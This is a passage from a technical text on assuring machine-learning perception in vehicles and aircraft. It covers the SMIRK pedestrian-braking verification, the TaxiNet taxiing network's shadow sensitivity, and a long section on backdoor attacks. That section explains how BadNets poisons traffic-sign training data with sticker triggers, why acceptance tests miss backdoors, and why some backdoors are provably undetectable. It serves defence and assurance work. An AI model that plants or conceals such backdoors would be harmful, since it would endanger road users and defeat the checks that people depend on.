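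Suppose instead that engineers had drawn the braking decision as a state machine and forgotten the stationary pedestrian. A reviewer could look for the requirement in the diagram and find nothing linked to it. If the diagram had a transition for "pedestrian moving" but none for "pedestrian stationary", running it with a speed of zero would show that the machine stays in its current state and the car does not brake. The engineers could then add one transition and see which other behaviour it affects.

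A missing case leaves no visible gap in a network. The network still produces an answer for a standing person, based on what it learned from moving ones, and that answer may well be right. SMIRK did brake for stationary pedestrians in later simulator tests, but nobody could have established that by inspecting the dataset or the weights. A repair is also harder to confine to the missing case, because adding images and retraining can change any of the weights, including those behind answers that were previously correct. The developers would have to repeat the earlier tests as well as run the new one.

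Both methods fail when nobody thinks of a case. For example, if the engineers never consider a person lying in the road, that case will be missing from the requirements, the diagram and the dataset.

### Training and verification

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small, fast relative of the network in the runway-sign study, with about 7.5 million weights. The team trained it from scratch and logged their choices, including the confidence threshold, the score above which the network reports a pedestrian. They set it at 0.448 to keep false positives on the tuning images to 0.1 per cent. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people, so setting it is a safety decision that trades one hazard against the other.

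The independent engineers then ran the network on the verification images, first alone and then with the second network, the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
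| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that the system with the anomaly detector meets every requirement, but the last row does not support that. The written requirement allows no more than 1 per cent of sequences to have more than one miss. In the results, the team applied a limit of 3 per cent without explaining the difference. Under the original wording, the pedestrian detector alone fails on false positives and the combined system fails on repeated misses, so neither version meets all four limits.

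The sequence results also measure how strongly errors in successive images depend on each other, which the runway-sign study did not. The detector alone missed about 0.14 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, two or more would occur in about 0.002 per cent of five-image sequences. The observed rate was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high.

### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

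An out-of-distribution detector is meant to detect inputs unlike those in the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder for this, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to rebuild the kinds of image it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, SMIRK ignores the pedestrian detection and leaves the braking to the driver.

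The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road made too little difference to the total reconstruction error. They then used only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. The autoencoder was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.

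It rejected every plain shape that the pedestrian detector had mistaken for a person, so the system met its limit on false positives. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, about nine for every false positive it removed within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues give counts for different groups, which show who was affected.

| Pedestrians in the verification images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
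|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m away | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Walking, all distances | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running, all distances | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Entering or leaving the picture | 16% | 22% |
| Woman in business clothes, all distances | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child, all distances | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker, all distances | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The system's results were worst for the child, but nearly all the misses occurred when the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. Within 80 metres, the system found the child in over 99 per cent of images. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group and found that the system still met the requirements.

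The construction worker deserved the same attention. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 wrongly rejected detections, all of which occurred within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about 29,000 images at that range. The combined system missed him in about 2,600 of them, or 9 per cent. The 7 per cent limit applies to all pedestrians together, and their average of 3.2 per cent hides this result. A 9 per cent miss rate for one figure is hard to reconcile with the requirement to recognise people regardless of appearance.

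The likely reason is that the autoencoder had learned to rebuild three adults in ordinary clothes. The same gap in training data that seriously affected the autoencoder had little effect on the pedestrian detector, which still found the worker almost every time. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a list of the dataset's contents.

Once SMIRK has classified an object as an anomaly, it keeps that classification regardless of later images. This prevents a cone from triggering the brakes in a later frame, but one wrong rejection can also disable emergency braking for a person throughout the car's approach. The trade-off is defensible in a driver-assistance system because an attentive driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The rule would need a different justification in a driverless car.

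The tests also provide little evidence of how SMIRK would handle other unfamiliar objects, such as deer, road signs or a coat blowing across the road. The simulator contains only what people add to it, and the only objects SMIRK had to reject were simple geometric shapes, such as cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the validity of their negative examples.

### Deployment in the simulator

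In the last AMLAS stage, developers put the component into the complete system and test whether it still meets the safety requirements. The team divided the possible situations by factors such as distance, speed and pedestrian type, which gave 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 that together included every pair of values at least once, and another 13 with plain shapes. They then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

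SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its initial speed of 16 metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked in this case but do not explain why the brakes had so little effect. The network detected the pedestrian in both cases, so no test on separate images could have revealed these collisions.

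The simulation may have made the radar's task easier than it would be on a road, because all the pedestrians had the same radar signature and all the shapes shared a simpler one. Processing an image took at most 52 milliseconds, well within the required 100, but the software was written in Python and ran in a simulation rather than on a car's computer. The team expects the requirements to carry over to real vehicles and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

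### What testing without failures can establish

SMIRK's verification set contains more than 200,000 images, but the number of images is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Suppose that a system fails in a proportion p of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials for this probability to fall to 5 per cent:

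(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. The 30,000 runway approaches mentioned earlier come from the same formula.

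The trials must also be independent and representative of actual use. SMIRK's verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios involving only three human figures. If every scenario were an independent success, the formula would support a failure rate below about 0.16 per cent. But the scenarios provide only three trials of whether SMIRK recognises people of different appearance. Three successes out of three would leave a failure rate of up to 63 per cent plausible, and the construction worker was not a clear success. The 25 simulator scenarios are not a random sample of driving either, because the team chose them to cover combinations of conditions.

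Direct testing is impossible for the most serious failures. Aviation's usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. Retraining the network would restart the count unless the developers could show that the old results still applied. Hand-written software would need just as many hours, but developers can make up for some of the missing test evidence by reviewing its logic line by line.

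### From failures per hour to failures per image

Developers can make the problem smaller by calculating how often the system actually depends on the component:

allowed failures per encounter = allowed failures per hour ÷ encounters per hour

Suppose that a car is allowed to fail to brake for a pedestrian once in 10 million hours, and that once in 10,000 hours a pedestrian is in its path and the driver does not react. The emergency brake may then fail in one such encounter in 1,000, and testers need 3,000 representative encounters instead of 30 million hours. But if drivers pay less attention because they trust the system, encounters become more frequent and the allowed failure rate per encounter falls. Adding a second, independent emergency brake could relax the target for each brake, provided that the two seldom fail in the same situations.

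The error limit for ghost braking must be much stricter because the network has more frequent opportunities to make this mistake. If the radar reports ten harmless objects an hour and the car must not brake for more than one of them in 100,000 hours, the network may be wrong about only one in a million. SMIRK's limit of 0.1 per cent of images would allow a ghost brake every 100 hours, even if the network examined only one image of each object. These figures are illustrative, but a developer needs to know how often the rest of the system will use the network before deciding how accurate it must be.

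Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the same kind of calculation for stop signs. They start from the number of signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, which developers might base on a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car is expected to pass gives the allowed probability of missing each one. They then use the camera's frame rate, the stopping distance and the rules for combining detections to work out how many images the network must get right, and conclude that it must detect a stop sign correctly in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres. Hawkins uses the same example for ISO/PAS 8800, but he helped to develop AMLAS, so his version is not independent confirmation. Neither publication gives the permitted number of misses or the expected number of signs, so readers cannot check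 the 95 per cent figure.

The example also allows the network to report a nonexistent stop sign in up to 1 per cent of images. At ten images a second, that could mean 360 false reports an hour. The limit is acceptable only if later code discards nearly all of them, for example by requiring several detections in a row or checking detections against a map. But errors in successive images may be related, as SMIRK's were, so developers have to test that code on whole image sequences.

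The final step is to choose a measure for the network itself. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single value can rarely define a safe level of performance, yet their example combines missed signs, false reports and position errors into one score, which must be at least 0.90. A network that misses too many signs could still pass if its boxes are very accurate. The developers would have to show that any network that passes also meets the three original limits, or test each limit separately, as SMIRK's team did.

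## A traffic-sign classifier attacked through its training data

SMIRK's developers generated their own images and trained their own detector, so the gaps in their data were accidental. Many developers rely on other people to collect images, label them or run the training, and any of them could deliberately corrupt the network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first clear demonstration of this with traffic signs.

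In the attack scenario, a customer sends a network design and training images to an outside company and receives trained weights. The customer does not fully trust the company, so she tests the network on images she has kept back and accepts it only if it is accurate enough. A dishonest company can pass this test with a backdoored network because the customer's images do not contain the trigger.

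### What the experiments found

The network was a Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that the runway-sign team later chose as its second network. It learned from 8,612 images of American roads to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. For the attack, Gu and colleagues did not change the network's architecture. They added mislabelled images to the training data, showing signs with a sticker on them. They tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and trained a separate network for each.

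| Network | Correct on all clean signs | Correct on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three networks. A separate limit for each class might have led her to reject the bomb network, which did 12 points worse than the honestly trained one on speed-limit signs. Even then, she would have learned only that it was poor at reading speed limits. The flower network would have been much harder to fault.

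Another version of the attack aimed to make the network give any wrong answer for signs marked with the yellow square. The network classified 86.4 per cent of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3 per cent of marked ones. The network without the backdoor still classified 82 per cent of marked signs correctly, so little of the failure came from the square covering part of the sign. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, although a single photograph is not enough to establish how reliable the effect would be from a moving car.

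Developers often start with a network trained by someone else and retrain its last layers for their own task. To test whether a backdoor would survive this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent for a network retrained from one without a backdoor. On marked signs, its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for the comparison network. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, since the network still classified most marked signs correctly. The 25 per cent drop in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the researchers deliberately strengthened the backdoor. That version scored 45.1 per cent on marked signs, but its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent.

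### Where an attacker can act

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the weights, the source code or the inputs the model receives in use. A backdoor attack normally requires someone to corrupt the training and someone to put the trigger in front of the camera later.

An attacker's first opportunity comes before the developer has any data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of backdoor defences, gives the example of an attacker who puts stickers on real stop signs so that passing cameras record them for a training set. A labelling contractor can change the labels. NIST warns that even an attacker with little money could control part of a public dataset. Pretrained weights can carry a backdoor into many products at once, and *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*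 (Chen and Babar, 2022) notes that shared open-source libraries also help attacks spread between systems. The training service has the most control. Training generally takes place on other companies' cloud servers, according to *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021).

Model-based design has its own points of attack, and several match those of a trained network.

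| Stage | Trained network | Model-based design |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the function | Collected images, outsourced labels | Requirements, diagram |
| Reusing others' work | Public datasets, pretrained weights, software libraries | Block libraries, software libraries |
| Producing the function | Training service, training code, random numbers | Code generator |
| Preparing it for the target computer | Network converter, compiler | Compiler |
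| Delivering it | Update channel | Update channel |

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack through a software tool. A compiler inserted a backdoor into a login program even though the source code of both programs was clean. A tampered code generator could do the same to a brake controller. Tool qualification is meant to find mistakes, so it offers limited protection against someone who replaces the tool after the assessment.

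The top rows of the table differ most. The manufacturer can name the few people who drew a brake controller's state-machine diagram. A road dataset has thousands of images from many sources, and some show public places that anyone can alter. Someone could therefore change the training data by sticking paper on a road sign, but could not add a transition to the state machine that way.

Known poisoning attacks have targeted systems other than traffic-sign classifiers. NIST's examples are a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-detection service, all of which kept learning from what users sent them. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A frozen network does not learn on the road, but a carmaker that regularly retrains it on images from customers' cars gives attackers a similar, though slower, way to poison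 it.

### Why reviews and acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Gu and colleagues first describe a backdoor that would be easy to see, in which one network classifies the sign, another detects the trigger, and a final layer chooses between their outputs. A reviewer would notice the extra parts because no requirement explains them. In the actual attack, training built the same behaviour into the weights without changing the network's design, so the source code looks like that of a network without the backdoor. Static analysis, which checks code for faults such as numerical overflow without running it, does not detect the backdoor either, because the network still does ordinary arithmetic, only with different weights.

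Acceptance tests miss the attack because Pai's formula for the probability of failure weights each wrong answer by how often its input occurs. Stop signs with a yellow square are normally so rare that misclassifying them adds almost nothing to the total. But an attacker who puts a square on a sign ensures that every passing car encounters one. A larger sample of ordinary driving does not help, because the formula assumes that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the network's weaknesses.

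Inspecting the network's internal activity is more promising. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only when the sticker was present, and they suggest examining parts of a network that stay inactive during validation. This resembles the search for unexecuted code in aviation software, but an inactive neuron may respond to something legitimate that the test images lack. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A backdoor works like the snowy background that the animal classifier learned to rely on by accident, except that someone planted it.

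### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm without the attacker's secret key can distinguish a classifier that has the backdoor from one that doesn't. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer she wants. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

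Their first proof applies to any classifier but assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the two differ would therefore mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The guarantee does not cover a customer who can read the network's code and weights.

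The second proof covers that customer too, but only for two simple kinds of classifier: those based on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave functions of the input, and random networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker trains with the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and training data cannot efficiently detect the change, provided that certain problems are as hard as researchers think. These are lattice problems for the Fourier classifier and finding a hidden pattern in random data for the network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for other training methods, so the proof does not cover a deep detector such as Faster R-CNN.

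The first proof applies to a carmaker that buys a sealed camera module, which is a good reason to demand the weights. If the carmaker has the weights, the attacker loses the guarantee that proof provides, but the carmaker still doesn't have a reliable test.

Goldwasser and colleagues also examined ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them correctly, but producing it takes considerably more computing than the training, and it does not help a customer who depends on the trainer to choose the method. Further training is unreliable because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input works only if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes will be.

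Kaneko (2026) argues in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels is in a weaker position. If training on labelled examples can teach a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the trigger rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

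The defender does need examples of the trigger, which a carmaker is unlikely to have before the first incident. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a network has a backdoor. Still, the two papers give a carmaker reason to worry more about a dishonest training service than a dishonest labeller, because the service can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

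### Established security measures

Most ordinary software security measures apply to datasets and weights with little change. Developers can restrict who may edit images and labels, log every change, and sign finished datasets and networks. Secure boot lets a computer start only software with a valid signature. Secure boot and signed updates protect a network file as well as they protect any other file.

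These measures work only if people use them. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks. They found 22 linked entries without a hash, a short fingerprint that lets users check whether a file has changed. The hash for one well-known network did not match its file, and none of the network's 24 user comments mentioned this. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack.

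A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, so if a supplier unknowingly signs a backdoored network, secure boot will accept it. Supplier control must therefore cover labelling firms, dataset publishers and training services. It should also cover the final conversion, because an attacker can act there too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a defence that works on a frozen weight file may fail after a single recompilation for particular hardware. Developers should therefore sign and test both the weights and the compiled network that goes into the vehicle.

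### Checking the data and the network

Data provenance is a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. NIST recommends it but gives no figures for how many attacks it prevents. An image can have a perfect record and still show a sign that an attacker altered before the photo was taken. Provenance is more clearly useful after an attack, when investigators can trace harmful images to their source and look for others from the same place.

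Label audits would work well against BadNets, because anyone who opens a poisoned image sees a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. The formula for tests without failures also gives the number of labels to check. If 0.5 per cent of images are poisoned, a random sample of 600 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the attacker poisons 0.05 per cent, the same chance requires a sample of 6,000. These figures assume that the reviewer never overlooks a wrong label.

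In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. An attacker might add a faint pattern to genuine images of speed-limit signs. If the network learns to treat the pattern as evidence of a speed limit, the same pattern on a stop sign can mislead it. A label audit will not find these attacks, but NIST notes that they usually need more poisoned images than attacks that change labels.

Automatic detection has a mixed record. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and tested a selection of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments. One was Spectral Signatures, which removes training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. Triggers still worked about 80 per cent of the time against this defence when 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

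Another defence, Meta-Sift, tries to select a clean part of the training data. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, it reduced the trigger's success rate to 1 per cent or less and kept the networks' accuracy at roughly 66 to 80 per cent. It was the only defence that worked at that scale. But on CIFAR-100 the networks' accuracy was about 12 per cent with Meta-Sift, even when nobody had poisoned the data. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably understated how well some of them work. A developer still cannot assume that a defence with good published results will suit a set of road images.

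A trigger search examines a finished network by looking for a small pattern that makes it give the same wrong answer on many different images. Abad and colleagues tried three detectors on sets of ten poisoned networks. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different architectures but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Nine years on, the original BadNets sticker is therefore fairly easy to detect. NIST explains that such searches generally assume a fixed pattern, so triggers that change from image to image are harder to find.

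Other detectors check each input while the network is in use. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers who know how these detectors work can make triggered images resemble normal ones. Abad and colleagues report that only about 58 per cent of the papers they reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5 per cent reported how long the defence takes to run. Leaving out the running time is a serious omission for embedded systems, because a check that delays braking may create a new hazard.

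Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In one that NIST describes, developers split the training data into separate parts, train a network on each, and let the networks vote. Suppose 70 of 100 networks vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned image is in only one part and can change at most one vote, so an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned images to produce a tie. But an attacker who poisoned 0.5 per cent of the BadNets dataset would have 43, more than twice that number. The vehicle would also have to run 100 networks on every image.

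*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that a developer's choice of defence also depends on what the developer can access. A carmaker that receives only finished weights cannot screen the training images, so it has to obtain evidence of screening from the supplier. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from the supply chain a "critical open problem".

### Stickers that fool an honest network

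An attacker can also leave the training alone and design an input that fools the finished network, which NIST calls evasion. For traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) mentions patches and projected light, and notes that physical changes may have to stay in place for a long time, during which road users could notice them. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that making a stop sign read as a speed-limit sign was probably the hardest of its attack scenarios, perhaps because the signs look so different. The BadNets networks made that mistake more than 90 per cent of the time; an attacker with access to the training can choose both the trigger and the error.

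Signatures and data audits cannot prevent evasion, because the network and its data are genuine. According to NIST, the defences that have held up comparatively well are training on adversarial examples, averaging outputs over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification. All three take computing time and tend to reduce accuracy or work only within limits. A car can also check the classifier's output against a map of stop-sign locations. This would help against a backdoor too, provided the map comes from an independent source.

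### How security standards treat datasets

Road-vehicle security standards cover datasets only indirectly. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, requires manufacturers to identify what needs protection, analyse the threats and manage their suppliers. A manufacturer can include training images and weights in that analysis, but the standard sets no specific requirements for them. UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system for vehicle approval, and UN Regulation 156 requires a controlled process for software updates. Together they give a manufacturer good reasons to protect the delivery of a retrained network, but they do not specify how to show that its training data were clean. The dataset analyses in ISO/PAS 8800 could be extended to cover deliberate changes, for example by asking who could alter each source and whether anyone would notice.

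Aviation's security process standard, DO-326A, covers unauthorised electronic interaction with aircraft systems but excludes physical attacks, so it is poorly suited to a sticker on a runway sign. EUROCAE's WG-114, the European aviation standards group writing ED-324, is also drafting a separate report on information security for AI-based systems. Both ED-324 and the report have a target date of 31 December 2026. Until they appear, an applicant who uses outside data or training will have to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough to show the integrity of that data or training.

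## A taxiing aircraft whose network used features nobody specified

An attacker who backdoors a network chooses the visual cue that changes its output, but a network can also become sensitive to a cue that nobody chose. This happened with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway.

TaxiNet receives pictures from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. It uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-coded controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, and the process repeats with a new picture. One wrong estimate does little harm because later ones correct it, but a series of errors in the same direction can steer the aircraft off the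 runway.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues looked for conditions in which it would stray further. Some of the researchers worked at Boeing, but the company did not tell those at Berkeley which images it had used to train the network, so they did not know where the gaps in the training data were.

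### Four thousand simulated runs

The researchers ran the whole loop in the flight simulator X-Plane. For each run, a program chose the aircraft's starting position and heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain, and a time between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course. It had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

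TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs. In 9.1 per cent, the aircraft left the runway. The researchers then repeated failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

TaxiNet consistently performed poorly in the dim light of early morning. It also performed poorly about 1,450 metres along the runway, where an intersection with another runway obscured the painted markings and the aircraft veered off. It was harder to explain why TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the picture was brightest, but badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, or why dark clouds made its performance worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm.

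A possible cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. Fremont and colleagues repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Because nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the shadow was a cause.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reached the same conclusion about a similar system. Its network was trained only on images taken at 9 am, and its success rate fell after 2 pm, when the shadow was visible. This study also used the X-Plane simulator, so neither study shows how strongly a real shadow would affect a real aircraft.

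Darkness can make TaxiNet repeat the same mistake, which is particularly harmful because a controller that keeps receiving the same false heading error will keep steering to correct it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares the network's estimates in bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing along it, the network was right 964 times in bright scenes and reported one particular heading error 44 times. In dark scenes, it was right 499 times and reported the same heading error 621 times.

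Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on images from a wide variety of scenes, without using more images than Boeing had.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

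Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the intersection remained difficult. The last network in the table rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the line. It also did worse than the other retrained networks elsewhere on the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had learned from random scenes, using 20 per cent more images, all from the intersection. Its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead raised it to 85 per cent. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for service.

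### Weights that anyone can read

A simple steering controller could use an equation like this:

steering angle = −(a × cross-track error + b × heading error)

A reviewer can check the sign and units of each term and trace the term to a requirement. If someone added a third term for the length of the aircraft's shadow, the reviewer would ask which requirement called for it.

TaxiNet's arithmetic is just as open to inspection. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a network of 24 layers, in which a layer of ten neurons feeds the two outputs. That final step uses 20 weights and normally two constants. A reviewer can read all 22 numbers without learning what they mean, because nobody knows what the ten neurons respond to. One might respond to the painted line, to any bright strip, or to the edge of a shadow on sunlit concrete. Each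 neuron depends on 50 others in the layer before it, which depend in turn on earlier layers, back to the pixels.

Engineers call a network like this opaque because they can see every weight but cannot tell from the weights which visual cue the output depends on. They therefore cannot check that cue against a requirement.

The same problem affects the requirements. Agogino and colleagues explain that engineers cannot express a condition on runway images in terms of pixels, so TaxiNet's formal safety properties cover only its outputs. The cross-track error must not exceed 10 metres, and the heading error must not exceed 90 degrees. A network that output zero for every image would satisfy both.

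Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns a cue that works on the training data but is not the one its developers intended, as with the classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them. When two cues always appear together, a network can learn either one and still give correct answers. If the painted line is the only sharp edge in the training images, a network can learn to follow sharp edges and score well until a shadow adds another one. This may have happened to TaxiNet, but the shadow experiment shows only that shadows disturb the estimates, not what the network relies on when there is no shadow.

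### What explanation methods can support

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. *VisualBackProp* (2016) used such maps to study a network that steers a car. The network had learned to follow lane markings, but on shadowed stretches of road it detected them only in the gaps between shadows. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) found in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* that Nvidia's steering network PilotNet also used bushes along the edge of the road. This gives a reviewer reason to test the network on roads without bushes.

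A saliency map can also look convincing without showing what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced very similar maps, which mostly traced edges in the image. On a runway, such a map could highlight the centreline even if the network had learned nothing about it.

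*VeriX* (2022) adds a mathematical guarantee. Its method finds a set of pixels such that small changes to all the others cannot move the output beyond a chosen tolerance. For a simple taxiing network that the researchers trained themselves, these pixels lay mainly along the centreline. This is better evidence than an ordinary saliency map, but the guarantee covers only one image at a time and pixel changes of up to 5 per cent, much less than the darkening caused by a hard shadow.

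Concept-based methods search a network's internal activity for features that people can name. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) tested rules that infer a feature of the image from the activity of certain neurons. On TaxiNet's test images, the rules for a visible shadow and a missing centreline were right every time they applied, but on the training images the centreline rule had recognised only 40 per cent of the cases in which the line was missing. That is a serious weakness, given what happened where the intersection obscured the markings. The rule for the label "Skid: no" had a precision of zero, probably because the test set contained very few such images. Even a perfect shadow rule would show only that the network detects shadows, not whether they affect its estimate of position.

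*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, with a method that searches for sets of concepts that are enough to produce an output, or that would change it if they were different. But the explanations depend heavily on how the software translates a network's activity into concepts. For one network's behaviour on cars, the leading explanation under one translation was the absence of "flight", which covered 88 per cent of cases. Under another, it was the combination of "wagon", "Continental", "Golf" and "Civic", which covered 17 per cent. An assessor who saw only one of these explanations could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

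Explanation methods are therefore most useful for finding suspicious cues that engineers can then test, as Fremont and colleagues did by switching off the shadow. None of these methods can show that engineers have found every cue the network uses.

### What EASA asks of developers

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out nine objectives for explaining a network to engineers, authorities and accident investigators. Under the first three, developers should identify who needs explanations, what each group needs, and which methods will provide it. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA lists saliency maps as one possible method, but says the list is illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

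The other six objectives concern the system in service. The system must indicate its confidence in its output. It must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, whether its outputs stay within their performance limits, and whether its confidence is high enough. Developers must record the results, along with enough data to explain the system's behaviour after an incident.

None of the nine objectives explicitly requires a developer to say which visual cue the network uses, which is realistic because current methods could not prove the answer. So much of what EASA calls explainability is monitoring, which can detect a problem without explaining it.

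He and Schumann addressed the shadow problem with a check of this kind, allowing their system to operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm. The limit is easy to implement and verify, but the success rate began to fall at 2 pm, half an hour before the cutoff. The position of a shadow also depends on the season and the direction of the runway, so clock time is a poor substitute for it.

### A monitor that can stop the aircraft

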